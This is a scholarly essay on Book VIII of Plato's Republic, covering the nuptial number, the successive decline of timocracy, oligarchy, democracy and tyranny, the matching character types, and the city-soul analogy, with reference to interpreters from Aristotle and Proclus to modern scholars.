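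This still leaves two accounts of the error. The first is that the rulers do not know the number, an interpretation that Karl Popper later used in his attack on Plato's politics. It is supported by the fact that Socrates has to call on the Muses to state the number, as if human beings would not find it by themselves. But the Muses never say that the rulers are ignorant of the number. At 546b they say that human fertility and barrenness escape the rulers. At 546d the rulers pair brides and grooms in ignorance of something the Greek refers to with a feminine plural pronoun, which agrees with "births" and not "number". People with the rulers' training could also certainly do the sums.

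A weaker version of this account is more plausible. The rulers might be able to do every calculation in the sentence and still not know that this number governs human births. They could not prove this by arithmetic. People learn the length of a natural cycle by watching it, as they learned the length of the year, so the rulers would depend on perception even to choose the right number.

The other possibility is that they know the number but misapply it. An exact period is no use without an exact starting point, which someone has to observe. Suppose that a woman's best time for bearing children begins exactly 7,500 days after her own conception. To use this rule, the rulers need to know the day she was conceived, but they know only the day she was born. If they assume a pregnancy of nine months, or about 270 days, and she was a seven-month child of 216 days, they will be 54 days off. Plato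 does not describe any such procedure, but he knew about the difficulty. In a passage of the *Laws* that Marongiu quotes, he says that it is practically impossible to tell on which day or night a couple will conceive (775c).

Proclus gives an answer of this second kind. He attributes the fall of the city to the rulers' perception, not their reasoning. The rulers use both together, and perception lacks the infallibility of pure intellectual contemplation. Identifying the right moment through the senses takes great care and good luck, and sooner or later the wise rulers get it wrong. Their errors then enter the calculations of later rulers.

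This explains why Plato mentions perception, and it fits his insistence that the rulers are wise. But Proclus may be too quick to rule out errors in calculation. Marongiu compares his comment with a passage of the *Theaetetus*, Plato's dialogue on knowledge, where Socrates examines the idea that false judgement arises only when people connect a thought with a perception (195c–196c). Socrates finds a counterexample in arithmetic. People who are thinking about the numbers five and seven themselves, not about five or seven men, sometimes conclude that they make eleven, and they make mistakes more often with larger numbers. The nuptial number is large on any solution, so the rulers could presumably miscalculate it.

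Even so, the error more likely lies in perception than in calculation. The city has several rulers at any time, all trained in mathematics, so they can check one another's calculations. Checking helps much less with a fact that none of them can observe, such as the moment of conception.

Socrates' remarks on astronomy in Book VII raise a further difficulty, which neither account covers. He says that a true astronomer would think it absurd to believe that the relation of day to night, or of the month to the year, never deviates, because these things are bodily and visible (530a–b). If the heavens deviate, human bodies surely do too. Even if the rulers knew the right number, started counting from the right day and calculated correctly, a couple might still fail to keep to the period that the number describes.

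## The four lesser regimes and what destroys each

The timocracy that results from the guardians' compromise still resembles Kallipolis in many ways. In the cities that follow, ability counts for less and less in choosing rulers, and the tyrant gets rid of men because they are able. The decline of the cities can be understood without the individual characters that Plato matches to them.

### Timocracy

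The guardians who struck the bargain, and later their successors, rule the timocracy. They are afraid to give office to clever men, because the city's clever men are no longer straightforward. They prefer spirited, simpler men who are better suited to war than to peace (547e–548a). Their caution is understandable after the mixing of the metals, but it also keeps out anyone who might bring philosophy back. The city takes honour as its good, especially honour won in war.

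Fossati lists four strengths that timocracy keeps from the old city: the citizens respect their rulers, and the rulers eat together, stay out of farming and trade, and train hard for war. Fighting was the auxiliaries' work in Kallipolis, but it is now the rulers' favourite occupation. Glaucon calls this regime "a mixture of good and evil" (548c).

The evil in timocracy is mostly a secret love of money. The rulers want gold and silver as much as any oligarch does, but they may not own it openly, so they hide it in private storerooms and spend it behind the walls of their houses. They are stingy with their own money but spend other people's freely. They run from the law "as boys from a father", because the city has trained them by force and not by persuasion (548a–c). Timocracy has kept part of the ban that the guardians of Kallipolis lived under, but has lost the upbringing that was meant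 to stop them wanting gold.

Lane's public lecture *Plato to Polybius on Constitutional Change* (2026) connects this portrait with the decline of Sparta in Plato's lifetime. Xenophon, an Athenian writer of the same period, reported that Spartans had once been afraid to be found with gold and that some now boasted of having it. Lane adds that other ancient writers also blamed Sparta's decline on the arrival of gold and silver money. Hidden greed was therefore a familiar explanation for a real city's decline, and Plato could have reached it without a theory of the soul.

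Private hoards destroy the timocracy by leading its rulers to compete in spending (550d–551a). Socrates compares wealth and virtue to weights in the two pans of a balance, so that as one rises in the rulers' esteem, the other sinks. Eventually they admire the rich man, put him in office and despise the poor man. Only then do they pass a law barring anyone with less than a fixed amount of property from office, which they impose by force of arms or terror (551b).

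### Oligarchy

In an oligarchy the rich rule, and the city treats wealth as its good. Socrates first attacks how it selects its rulers. If shipowners chose pilots by wealth and turned away a poor man who was the better pilot, the voyage would go badly. Governing a city is harder than steering a ship, so choosing rulers by wealth does even more harm (551c).

His second complaint is that an oligarchy is two cities, one of the rich and one of the poor, who live in the same place and plot against each other. Shorey notes that Aristotle found this absurd. The timocracy was also divided, between masters and the people they had enslaved. But an oligarchy adds a new group, poor people who used to be rich.

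The division between rich and poor makes it hard to fight a war. The rulers must either arm the poor, whom they fear more than the enemy, or fight alone, though they are few. They also dislike paying for wars. And the same people farm, handle money and serve as soldiers, although Socrates has insisted since the founding of Kallipolis that each person should do one job (551d–552a).

Socrates says the "greatest of all such evils" in an oligarchy is that a man may sell everything he owns and go on living in the city with no function, neither as a craftsman nor as a soldier. The earlier cities did not allow this. He calls such men drones, after the bees that eat honey without making any. Even when they had money, they only looked like members of the ruling class, because all they did was spend it. Drones without a sting end up as beggars, and those with one become thieves and temple-robbers (552a–d).

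The rulers of an oligarchy do control its drones, watching the criminals among them and holding them down by force (552e). Socrates adds that the drones stay weak there because the city gives them no honour and keeps them out of office, so they get no practice (564d). The rulers are also orderly and thrifty, at least with their own money.

But lending, the oligarchs' main way of making money, keeps producing more drones. Suppose a young man inherits a farm worth 3,000 drachmas and borrows 1,000 against it to spend on parties. When he cannot repay, the lender gets the farm at a low price, and the young man joins the poor. The lender now has more property and therefore more standing. Since the rulers owe their offices to their wealth, they do not want to restrain young spenders by law (555c).

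Socrates names two laws that would help, but the oligarchs will not pass either. One would stop people from doing as they like with their property, so the heir could not lose his farm. The other would make most voluntary contracts "at the contractor's risk" (556a–b). A lender could then no longer count on the courts to recover his 1,000 drachmas, and would presumably lend only to people he trusted. Socrates thinks this would make the pursuit of money less shameless and prevent many of the evils he has described. Shorey points to passages in the *Laws* where Plato again refuses to enforce contracts about money.

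The ruined men therefore stay in the city, armed and in debt, and hate the people who took their estates. The rulers meanwhile let their own children grow up idle and soft (556b–c). The two groups notice the difference when they travel or serve in the army together. A lean, sunburnt poor man stands in the battle line beside a fat rich man raised in the shade, and sees him panting and helpless. He concludes that such men stay rich only because the poor are cowards, and when the poor are alone together, they say of the rich that "our men are good for nothing" (556d).

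After that, civil war can start easily. Socrates compares the city to an unhealthy body, which falls ill at a slight push from outside or with none at all. The fighting may start when one party calls in help from an oligarchy abroad, or the other from a democracy, but it can also start without outside help (556e).

The revolution against oligarchy is hard to reconcile with Socrates' earlier rule that constitutions change only when the ruling class divides (545d). He describes no quarrel among the oligarchs still in power. The nearest thing to a split is that lenders ruin some of the class's young men, who then drop out of it, so the rule holds only if these men still count as members.

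### Democracy

A democracy begins when the poor win, kill some of their opponents, banish others and give everyone who remains an equal share in citizenship and office (557a). They fill most offices by lot. Shorey notes that Isocrates, who taught rhetoric at Athens in Plato's time, thought the lot undemocratic because it might put men with oligarchic sympathies into office. Socrates worries instead that democrats do not care how a politician has lived or what he has practised, and honour him if he merely says that he loves the people. When describing Kallipolis, he had said that nobody without an extraordinary nature becomes good unless his childhood games and pursuits are good (558b–c).

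The democratic city takes freedom as its good. Citizens speak freely and live as they please. Nobody has to hold office, however well qualified, or obey a ruler, or fight when the others do. Men sentenced to death or exile walk the streets, and nobody seems to notice them (557b–558a).

Socrates says that many people would think a democracy the most beautiful of cities, like a cloak embroidered in every colour. He is mostly being ironic, but he also says that anyone who wants to found a city, as he and his friends have been doing, should go to a democracy and choose a model there, as if in a bazaar of constitutions (557d). The compliment has some truth in it, because their own conversation takes place in the port of democratic Athens.

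Socrates gives a more orderly picture of democracy when he explains how it falls, dividing the city into three classes (564c–565a). The first class, the drones, now runs the city. The fiercest drones make speeches and do the public business, while the rest buzz around the platform and shout down anyone who disagrees. The second class is the rich, who are the most disciplined people in a city where everyone is after money, and whose wealth feeds the drones. The third and largest class is the small farmers, who work their own land and mostly keep out of politics, but are the strongest class whenever they meet in the assembly.

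In *Plato's Two Democracies*, Legutko argues that these two pictures describe different regimes. In what he calls anarchistic democracy, nobody really governs, and money is one desire among many. Populist democracy has a class structure, a fairly stable government and a continuing struggle over wealth. He quotes the philosopher Julia Annas, who objects that Athens was a populist democracy and far less tolerant than the city Socrates describes.

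The two pictures differ because the first describes how the citizens live and the second describes who governs them, but they probably belong to the same city. Socrates says that the class of drones grows up in a democracy "because of the licence" (564d), so the freedom in the first picture explains the politicians in the second.

Legutko also thinks that anarchistic democracy could be the starting point for rebuilding the ideal city. Philosophers must begin with a clean slate (501a), and in Book VII Socrates suggests sending everyone over ten into the countryside so that the philosophers can bring up the children themselves (541a). Legutko says that a democracy has so few settled institutions that a reformer would meet little resistance. This is hard to believe, because Socrates says that democratic citizens come to resent the slightest hint of servitude (563d), and they would surely object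 to losing their children.

### Tyranny

Socrates traces the fall of democracy first to its thirst for freedom. Bad leaders serve the city freedom like undiluted wine, and it becomes drunk (562c–d). It punishes officials who do not allow it enough freedom and calls them oligarchs. Fathers fear their sons, and teachers flatter their pupils. Slaves are as free as the people who bought them, and even horses and donkeys bump into anyone who does not get out of their way. In the end the citizens ignore the laws too, so that they have no master of any kind (563a–d).

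Lawlessness turns into tyranny through conflict among the three classes. The leading drones take money from the rich, hand some of it to the people and keep the largest share. The rich defend themselves in the assembly, and their enemies accuse them of plotting to bring back oligarchy. The charge may be false at first, but when the rich see the people, misled by it, trying to harm them, they become real oligarchs whether they want to or not (565a–c). The two sides then prosecute each other, and the people choose one man as their champion and build him up.

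The champion becomes a tyrant by shedding a fellow citizen's blood. Socrates recalls a story about a shrine of Zeus in Arcadia, where anyone who tastes human flesh mixed with the other sacrificial meat turns into a wolf. Likewise, a champion who has a man killed on a false charge and hints that he will cancel debts and divide up the land must either be killed by his enemies or become a tyrant (565d–566a). If his enemies drive him out, he comes back stronger. When they plot to murder him, he asks the people for a bodyguard, and the people grant it, "fearing for him but unconcerned for themselves" (566b).

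*Plato's Theory of Democratic Decline* (Fissell, 2011) examines whether the leaders or the people are to blame for democracy's decline. Some passages in Plato make the leaders responsible, since they serve the wine of freedom and mislead the people with false charges. Elsewhere the people seem to be in control, because they punish leaders who refuse them and nothing can stop them once they assemble. Fissell concludes that the two share the blame and work together, and that the underlying motive of both is greed for material wealth, not simply love of freedom.

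The text supports him well on the first point. A leader who tried to restrain the people would lose his position to one who did not, so the people's taste decides which leaders they get, and those leaders then encourage that taste. Greed also matters a great deal, since the small farmers seldom attend the assembly without a share of the money (565a). But greed does not explain why the people grant the bodyguard, which they do out of fear for their champion, or why the drones, harmless enough under the oligarchs, now hold power. Socrates needs the freedom that lets anyone into politics to explain the drones' power. Greed seems to provide the motive, and freedom removes the restraints on it.

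Once in power, the tyrant smiles at everyone, denies that he is a tyrant, cancels debts and gives out land (566d–e). This is the only good Socrates credits to the regime, and it does not last. After dealing with his exiled enemies, the tyrant keeps starting wars so that the people need a leader. The war taxes also keep them too poor and busy to plot against him, and he can arrange for the enemy to kill any free spirits he suspects (566e–567a).

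The bravest of the men who helped the tyrant to power begin to criticise him openly. He has to remove them, and then everyone else of any worth, whether friend or enemy. The rulers of Kallipolis watch the young closely so that they can promote the brave and the wise, but the tyrant must watch just as closely for anyone brave, great-souled, wise or rich so that he can destroy them (567b–c). Socrates calls this the opposite of what doctors do, since they remove the worst from a body and leave the best.

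The killings make the tyrant more hated, so he needs more guards. He hires foreigners and frees the citizens' slaves to serve beside them (567d–e). To pay them he uses up the temple treasures and his victims' property, and then makes the people support him. They protest that a grown son should not live off his father, and they order him to leave, but by then he is stronger than they are and has taken their weapons. They tried to avoid serving free men and have become the slaves of slaves (568d–569c). Socrates ends the city's story there, without saying how a tyranny ends.

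### Whether each city dies of its own good

When Socrates introduces tyranny (562b–c), he says that an insatiable desire for what a regime takes as its good, and the neglect of everything else, destroys both oligarchy and democracy. Oligarchy's good was wealth, and its citizens neglected everything else to make money. Democracy falls through the same excess in its pursuit of freedom. Socrates states this rule only for these two cities, but Shorey calls it a Platonic thought that every form of government ruins itself by its own excess.

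It fits oligarchy very closely. Because the rulers want more wealth, they lend to young spenders and refuse the laws that would save those spenders from ruin. They neglect everything else, including their children's training, and so cannot defend what they have. Their pursuit of money is enough to explain the revolution.

The rule also fits democracy, but Socrates adds two other explanations. One is a general law that excess tends to produce its opposite in the seasons, plants, animals and above all political life, so that too much freedom leads to too much slavery (564a). The other is the drones, whom he now identifies as the disease that destroys both oligarchy and democracy (564b). The drones are compatible with the rule, because the pursuit of wealth creates them and the pursuit of freedom puts them in charge. The law of opposites adds much less, because it predicts that freedom will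 turn into slavery but doesn't explain how. Socrates needs the accusations, the champion and the bodyguard to explain that.

Timocracy is harder to fit to the rule, because its good is honour but money destroys it. The rulers' habit of competing, which McAleer stresses, brings it closer. So does the fact that what brings a man honour depends on what other people admire. If the rulers come to admire wealth, a man who wants honour has a reason to get rich. But this is still not the failure that the rule describes. Unlike the oligarchs, who ruin themselves by wanting more and more wealth, the timocrats stop caring about honour for its own sake and want something else.

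The rule does not work for Kallipolis. Socrates never says what the city takes as its good. McAleer suggests justice, which seems the best candidate, but nobody in Book VIII pursues justice too far. The city falls because its rulers pair couples at the wrong time. Socrates does not name tyranny's good either, and he never describes how tyranny falls, so the rule cannot be applied to it.

The Pomona College notes describe a looser pattern, in which the later cities produce their own destroyers, and it covers timocracy as well. Each new city takes on the character of the people who brought down the last one. Timocracy's rulers, who hoard gold in secret, go on to establish rule by the rich, and the spendthrifts oligarchy produces become the politicians of the democracy. This pattern explains less than the rule does about why any particular city fails, but it better explains what kind of city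 follows.

### Why there are four

Socrates says he chose these regimes because they have names in common use (544c), though timocracy turned out to need a new name, and because a full list would be impracticable (548d). This suggests that he might have chosen others.

Enache (2023) argues in *The Principle of Decay* that the four steps form a systematic account based on the three parts of the city and the soul, rejecting the common view that this part of the dialogue is a confusing, unstructured narrative. The obvious difficulty is that if reason rules in Kallipolis, only spirit and appetite remain, which would give two bad regimes instead of four.

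The easiest way to match the four lesser regimes to parts of the soul is to divide appetite into three kinds. Socrates distinguishes necessary appetites, such as the desire for plain food, from unnecessary ones that training could remove (558d–559c), and in Book IX he calls some of the unnecessary ones lawless (571b). Timocracy would then correspond to spirit, oligarchy to the necessary appetites, democracy to necessary and unnecessary appetites on equal terms, and tyranny to rule by the lawless ones.

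This explains both the number and the order of the regimes, but democracy fits it badly. Johnstone (2013) argues that desires of every kind rule the democratic man briefly, one after another, rather than appetite as a whole or one class of appetites. The text supports this, since the man sometimes exercises, enters politics or takes up philosophy (561c–d). If Johnstone is right, democracy has no ruling part of its own and differs from the other regimes in not ranking desires at all.

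In *The Unity of the Virtues and the Degeneration of Kallipolis*, Boone instead matches each regime with the loss of one virtue.

| Regime | Ruling part, if appetite is divided | Virtue that fails, according to Boone |
|---|---|---|
| Timocracy | Spirit | Wisdom |
| Oligarchy | Necessary appetites | Courage |
| Democracy | All appetites equally | Moderation |
| Tyranny | Lawless appetites | Justice |

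The first two pairs work well, since timocracy keeps clever men out of office and the oligarchs make poor soldiers. But Socrates says that honouring wealth is already incompatible with moderation in an oligarchy (555c–d), and the guardians commit an injustice at the start of the timocracy by enslaving the producers. Boone can reasonably answer that the virtues depend on one another, so that losing one damages the rest, but assigning one virtue to each regime is then less convincing.

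Hitz (2010), in *Degenerate Regimes in Plato's Republic*, reads the decline as the progressive decay of the rule of reason in an extended conflict between reason and appetite. The bad regimes keep weak versions of the virtues, which she calls "shadow-virtues". These rest on appearances and are maintained by force.

Much of the political story supports her view. The timocrats leave money alone in public because the law forbids it, but enjoy it in private. The oligarchs keep order by holding criminals down. In both cities good behaviour depends on a restraint that few people accept willingly, so it fails when the restraint weakens. The scene in the battle line matters so much for the same reason. The poor see that the rich have become too soft to use force, which was almost all that protected the rich.

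Democracy is again the difficult case. The democratic city hardly forces anyone to do anything, so it is unclear which virtue force could preserve there. Socrates presents its gentleness towards condemned men, which looks like a virtue, as a failure to enforce the law. The tyrant has a great deal of force and uses it mainly against good people. Hitz's account therefore works best for the first two regimes, where the rulers still want to look better than they are.

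## How each kind of character is passed from father to son and altered

After each regime, Socrates describes the man who resembles it and explains his character by how he grew up. In each case a son starts with his father's values and ends with different ones. The fathers bring up their own sons, in cities that give them little help. Plato could not have told such stories about the guardians of Kallipolis, who have no private families and do not know which children are theirs.

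The stories also leave out the mistimed births that ruined Kallipolis. Socrates says the first son is not bad by nature (550b) and the third has a better nature than the people who corrupt him (572c). The sons' upbringing and company are enough to change them.

### The good man's son

The first father is a good man in a badly governed city. He keeps out of politics and the courts, and would rather accept a loss than go to trouble over it (549c). His wife resents his lack of office, which makes other women look down on her. She also sees that he cares little about money, does not fight back in public quarrels and is always absorbed in his own thoughts. She tells her son that his father is unmanly and too easygoing. Even loyal servants urge the boy to grow up and punish the debtors his father never prosecutes. In the streets he hears people call those who do their own work fools and praise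 those who meddle (549d–550a). Fossati points out that Book IV defines justice as "doing one's own work", so these people are mocking justice.

The boy also listens to his father and watches how he lives. His father strengthens the reasoning part of his soul, while everyone else strengthens appetite and spirit. He compromises, as the guardians did when they divided up the land, and hands control to spirit (550b). He grows up proud and ambitious. As a young man he despises money, but he comes to love it as he ages, because he lacks what Socrates calls the best guardian of virtue, "reason mixed with musical training" (549b).

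Fossati suggests that the father has little influence because he has so little standing. He avoids meddling by staying out of public life, but his son never sees anyone respect him for it. Fossati also thinks this city has only just emerged from the guardians' quarrel and is not yet a full timocracy. Socrates does not say this, but it would explain why a man ruled by reason is living there.

### The ruined general's son

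The timocratic man's son at first imitates his father, who has been a general or held some other high office. Then he sees his father crash into the city "as against a reef" (553b). Informers drag the father into court, and the court executes him, exiles him, or strips him of his rights and all his property.

Frightened and poor, the son throws ambition off the throne in his soul and puts the love of money there, dressed like the king of Persia. He makes reason and spirit sit on the ground beside it as slaves. Reason may now work out only how to turn a little money into more, and spirit may admire only wealth and the wealthy (553b–d). Adeimantus thinks this is the quickest and surest way for ambition to turn into greed.

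This son gives up his father's devotion to honour without anyone arguing him out of it. Honour depends on other people, and he has watched them take away his father's in a single trial. They took the money too, but he can earn that back by himself through work and saving.

The man he becomes behaves well in most of his dealings. Socrates says his real character shows in how he treats an orphan in his care, whom he can cheat without punishment. In ordinary business he is terrified of losing what he owns, so he holds down his bad desires by "compulsion and fear" rather than by persuading them that they are wrong (554c–d). He is therefore two men rather than one, though his better desires usually win. He is the clearest example of the "shadow-virtues" that Hitz describes in *Degenerate Regimes in Plato's Republic*, because only force keeps him looking honest.

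### Necessary, unnecessary and lawless desires

Socrates divides desires into necessary and unnecessary ones before he explains the miser's son. A desire is necessary if we cannot get rid of it or if satisfying it does us good. It is unnecessary if a person could lose it through training from childhood and it does him no good, or even harms him (558d–559a). The desire for bread is necessary on both counts, since people die without food. The desire for something tasty to eat with the bread is necessary so far as it contributes to health. A desire for fancier food is unnecessary, because most people could train themselves out of it and it harms both body and soul. Socrates adds that unnecessary desires cost money, while necessary ones help a person earn it by keeping him fit for work (559c), so a miser can satisfy the necessary ones without guilt.

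McAleer finds it awkward to call the desire for tasty food necessary when people can learn to live without it. He prefers the view of the later Greek philosopher Epicurus, who counted a desire as necessary only if leaving it unsatisfied causes physical pain. This objection is mostly about the word "necessary", since Socrates is consistent in holding that benefit alone is enough to make a desire necessary. McAleer's example of wine, which is harmless for most diners but ruinous for an alcoholic, raises a harder problem. If the same desire is necessary in one person and unnecessary in another, a father cannot teach his son the difference from a list, because he has to know what is good for that particular son.

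In Book IX Socrates distinguishes the lawless desires, the worst of the unnecessary ones (571b–572b). They include desires for incest, murder and any food, however forbidden. Socrates thinks everyone probably has them. They come out in dreams, when reason is asleep and the "beastly and savage part" of the soul is full of food and wine. In some people the laws and the better desires, helped by reason, remove them almost completely, but in others many strong ones remain.

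### The miser's son

The miser brings up his son to be thrifty and gives him no other education. Like his father, the boy holds down his expensive desires by force. Then he tastes the "honey of the drones" (559d), the idle spendthrifts who can offer him every kind of pleasure. Socrates describes what follows as a civil war. The drones' desires strengthen similar desires in the boy, while his father and relatives support his thrifty side by scolding him. Sometimes he feels ashamed, and order returns. But because his father does not know how to bring up a child, new desires grow unnoticed to replace the ones the boy has driven out (560a–b).

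Eventually the desires seize the citadel of the son's soul, which is empty of the studies and "true arguments" that would have guarded it (560b). False arguments take their place, and he stops listening to advice from older people. Under their influence he calls moderation cowardice, anarchy freedom and shamelessness courage (560d–e), so his father's virtues now sound like faults to him. The father has no answer to this, since he practised thrift out of fear and never needed an argument for it.

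If the son is lucky, he calms down as he gets older and lets some of the banished desires back in. From then on he treats all pleasures as equals and gives in to each in turn, as if choosing them by lot. He drinks heavily to the music of the flute, then drinks only water and diets. Sometimes he exercises, sometimes he does nothing, and sometimes he dabbles in philosophy or jumps up in the assembly and says whatever comes into his head (561a–d). If anyone tells him that some pleasures are better than others, he denies it.

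### The democrat's son

This man has a son, whom he brings up in his own ways. The son meets the same kind of tempters, who lead him towards utter lawlessness and call it complete freedom, while his father and relatives support his more moderate desires. When the tempters see no other way to control him, they plant in him a ruling passion of mad erotic love as the champion of his idle desires (572d–573a). This passion has madness for its bodyguard, and it kills or drives out any decent opinion still capable of shame. Socrates borrows these details from his account of the democratic city's fall.

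The son then does awake what he did only in dreams when he was still "under the control of his father and the laws" (574d–e). He spends his income, borrows, and uses up his share of the estate. After that he robs his parents, by deceit if he can and otherwise by force.

His father is poorly placed to stop him, because he says that all pleasures deserve equal honour and so can give his son no reason to refuse this one. Socrates attributes the father's own escape from ruin to luck and growing older (561a–b), neither of which a father can teach.

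### Values without reasons

In McAleer's account, reason restrains bad desires in the philosopher, shame in the timocratic man, and fear in the oligarchic man. The democratic man wavers between shame and fear, and the tyrannical man has neither. This sequence also helps explain why the fathers' values are hard to pass on. The oligarchic miser saves because he once lost everything. He can train his son to save, but the son has never been poor, so he copies the habit without the fear behind it. The ambitious timocratic general's values depend on a city that rewards them, and his son sees the city turn on his father.

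The good man at the start fits this pattern less well. He apparently lives by reason, and since he develops his son's reason, he presumably tries to explain why he lives as he does. His son hears him and still gives way, because he lacks the musical training that would have made him love the right things before he could understand why. Shorey links the passage about reason and music (549b) to the one about the empty citadel (560b), and both describe a guard that should live inside the soul. In Kallipolis the whole city helps to provide this guard. A father who has to provide it alone, against his own household and neighbours, will probably fail even if he is a good man.

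Outsiders also play a larger part here than in the decline of the cities. An unhealthy city can fall into civil war without outside help, but each of these sons changes under pressure from other people. Even the good man's wife judges him by what other women think of her.

### Whether the men explain the cities

Socrates says that regimes come from the characters of their citizens (544d–e). He makes a similar claim in Book IV, that a city can get its spirit only from spirited people, such as the Thracians and Scythians (435e). These claims could mean that most citizens must have the character in question, or only that some must.

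Williams (1973), in *The Analogy of City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, argues that neither answer suits everything Plato says. The University of Vermont's *Bernard Williams on "The analogy of city and soul in the Republic"*, a set of course notes, takes his argument step by step. It starts with the "whole–part" rule, under which a city has a quality when all or most of its people have it. The rule works for some qualities and not for others. A crowd of angry sailors is an angry crowd, but a crowd of large sailors may be a small crowd. When applied to justice, it leads to a contradiction:

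1. A person is just when reason rules in his soul.
2. The producers, who are the majority in Kallipolis, correspond to appetite, so appetite and not reason must rule in them.
3. Most people in Kallipolis are therefore unjust.
4. By the whole–part rule, Kallipolis is unjust.

Plato could reply that the producers have enough reason to accept the rulers' orders. But if the soul is built like the city, appetite in the soul must also have a little reason. Appetite then becomes a small soul with three parts, whose own appetite needs reason too, and so on without end.

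Kapantais, in *L'analogie platonicienne entre l'âme et la cité*, blames the problem on a modern prejudice. On his reading, a just city eventually makes it possible for its members to behave justly, but it can count as just even if they don't. This defends Kallipolis well, since Socrates defines the city's justice by who does which work. It is less useful for the four lesser regimes, which Socrates says come from their citizens' characters.

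Williams considers a second rule for those regimes, under which a city takes its character from its leading citizens. Only the rulers of a timocracy would then need to be timocratic. This must be right, because the rulers have enslaved the producers, who make up most of the population. The Pomona College notes apply the same rule to oligarchy and tyranny.

Democracy is an exception to the rule that a city has the character of its rulers. The people rule, so most of them should be democratic men, but Socrates says that every kind of person lives there (557c). Imagine a city of ninety citizens, in which thirty spend their whole lives on athletics, thirty on business and thirty on philosophy. This city has all the variety of a democracy but no democratic men, since a democratic man would take up all three pursuits within a month. If all ninety were democratic men, each would lead a varied life,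 but they would all have the same character. According to the University of Vermont notes, Williams thinks Plato has confused these two cities.

The charge seems fair, and Socrates' account of who runs a democracy makes the problem worse. Drones, who are ruled by unnecessary desires (559d), do most of the governing. The democratic man spends as much on necessary pleasures as on unnecessary ones, so he is not a typical drone either.

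Lear (1998), in *Inside and Outside the Republic*, looks for causes instead of a rule. As Fossati explains his view, people absorb the culture around them, above all in childhood, and later shape their city to match the characters they have formed. Lear calls these processes internalization and externalization. Fossati adds that a city's character is not an average of its citizens' characters, because only some people succeed in shaping the city. This gives a reason for Williams's second rule. The good man's son is a good example of internalization, since he learns the city's values from his mother before he is old enough to take part in its politics.

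Ferrari, in *City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, rejects both approaches. He holds that Socrates describes cities and men on "parallel but entirely separate tracks" (quoted in Fossati). The miser treats his desires as oligarchs treat the poor, but he need not rule an oligarchy or even live in one. Many readers take Socrates' remark that characters "tip the scales" (544e) to mean that some citizens outweigh the others, while Ferrari takes it to mean that character outweighs every other influence on a city. Fossati replies that, on either translation, Socrates has just made a causal claim, that regimes come from people's characters.

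Ferrari and Fossati also disagree about whether the timocratic man is the same person as the timocratic ruler. Ferrari says they treat money differently, because the rulers hoard it in secret while the man scorns it in his youth and later enjoys it openly. Fossati answers that Plato never says the man enjoys money openly, only that he loves it more as he ages. He also finds that the man and the rulers are both better at war than at discussion and have had too little musical education. His case is persuasive for timocracy, but he admits that each of the other regimes would need a separate argument.

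The family stories of the later regimes also support Ferrari. The oligarchs of the city bring up their children in idleness and luxury (556b–c), but the oligarchic man brings up his son to be thrifty. The informers who ruin the timocratic father would fit better in the courts of democratic Athens than in a city like Sparta. The rulers of the timocracy turned it into an oligarchy by competing with one another to spend, and Socrates never says that the ruined man's son, or anyone like him, did so. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2003) accepts that people of the matching type do not predominate in the lesser regimes, though its reviewer thinks Ferrari still gives Plato too much credit for coherence.

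Plato probably believed in the two processes that Lear describes, but he does not use them to connect every man with his city. This weakens an inference in Book IX, where Socrates says that the men compare in virtue and happiness just as their cities do (576c). If the likeness is only a metaphor, the misery of a city under a tyrant is no evidence that a tyrannical man is miserable, and Socrates has to examine the man himself to show that he is.

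Tyranny is the only regime for which he explains how men of the matching type produce it. If a city has few tyrannical men, they leave to serve a tyrant elsewhere or fight as mercenaries, or in peacetime they stay and become thieves and false witnesses. When they and their followers become numerous, even if they are not a majority, they use the people's folly to make a tyrant of the one with "the greatest and mightiest tyrant in his own soul" (575a–d). McAleer doubts that this man could succeed, because he resembles an addict out of control more than the cold, calculating tyrant whom Thrasymachus praised. He is easy to imagine as one of the thieves, but much harder to imagine winning over a whole city with smiles and promises, as the tyrant does in Book VIII.

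## Whether the decline is inevitable and its order fixed

Book VIII can be read as claiming both that Kallipolis must eventually fall and that timocracy, oligarchy, democracy and tyranny must then follow in that order. These claims need separate arguments, because a city's fall could be inevitable without determining which regimes come next.

### The argument that Kallipolis must fall

The Muses' reasoning at 546a has three steps:

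1. Everything that has come into being will perish.
2. Kallipolis has come into being.
3. Kallipolis will therefore perish.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true of any city that people found. The first, that whatever comes into being must decay, is harder to assess. Plato does not argue for it here, and he makes an exception to it in the *Timaeus*, where the universe has a beginning but will not dissolve, because its maker does not want to undo good work (41a–b). A city has no such protector, so Plato could limit the premise to human things, where experience supports it, but he would then have a strong generalisation rather than a proof.

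Even if the premise is true, the argument doesn't show when or why Kallipolis will fall. It would be just as sound if an earthquake destroyed the city after ten thousand years of perfect government. To show that the city will decay from within, Plato needs the rest of the Muses' speech, about the fertile seasons and the number that governs births.

In the *Politics*, Aristotle complains that Socrates gives no cause of change peculiar to the best city (V.12, 1316a). The principle that nothing lasts applies to every city, so it does not explain why this one fails. He accepts that nature may sometimes produce people whom no education can make good, but he asks why this should happen in the best city more than in any other.

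Aristotle is right about the general principle, but the danger of mistimed marriages is specific to Kallipolis. Other cities let people marry when they like, so each generation presumably contains a mixture of good and bad births. Kallipolis arranges its guardians' marriages at common festivals, so one wrong decision can spoil a whole generation of future rulers. This answers Aristotle, but it means that the danger comes from the city's own breeding programme rather than from the nature of everything that exists.

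Aristotle also asks why things that did not begin together should change together. He asks whether something that comes into being the day before a cycle ends will change the next day along with far older things. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the number measures. If it measures a period of the whole universe, such as the 36,000 years that fit Adam's solution, a newborn child and an old city would reach the end of it on the same day, which is absurd as an account of fertility. If the rulers count 7,500 or 10,000 days from each person's conception, the objection fails. The Muses probably do not have a single cycle for everything in mind, since they give different creatures cycles of different lengths.

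### Whether a better city could last

If the breeding programme is to blame, a city that depended on it less might last longer. But the rulers' calculations may have been wrong from the beginning because of the way Socrates founds the city. He has the philosophers send away everyone over ten and keep the children (541a). These children come from an ordinary city, where nobody timed marriages or kept the records that a breeding calculation would need. The founders also hope that the rulers will believe the noble lie, and a ruler who thought the earth had given birth to his ancestors would have trouble tracing their descent.

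On this view, only a different founding would save Kallipolis, not better mathematics, and a founding without the expulsion or the lie might not produce Kallipolis at all. The wording of 546b is an obstacle, because the Muses say the guardians will at some time have children out of season, which suggests that they get it right until then. But an error can exist for a long time before it matters. A calendar of exactly 365 days, for example, loses about one day every four years, so a midsummer festival would hardly seem to move for a decade or two, but after about 360 years it would fall near the spring equinox. Plato does not describe an error of this kind, though it would explain how wise rulers could go wrong without changing anything they did.

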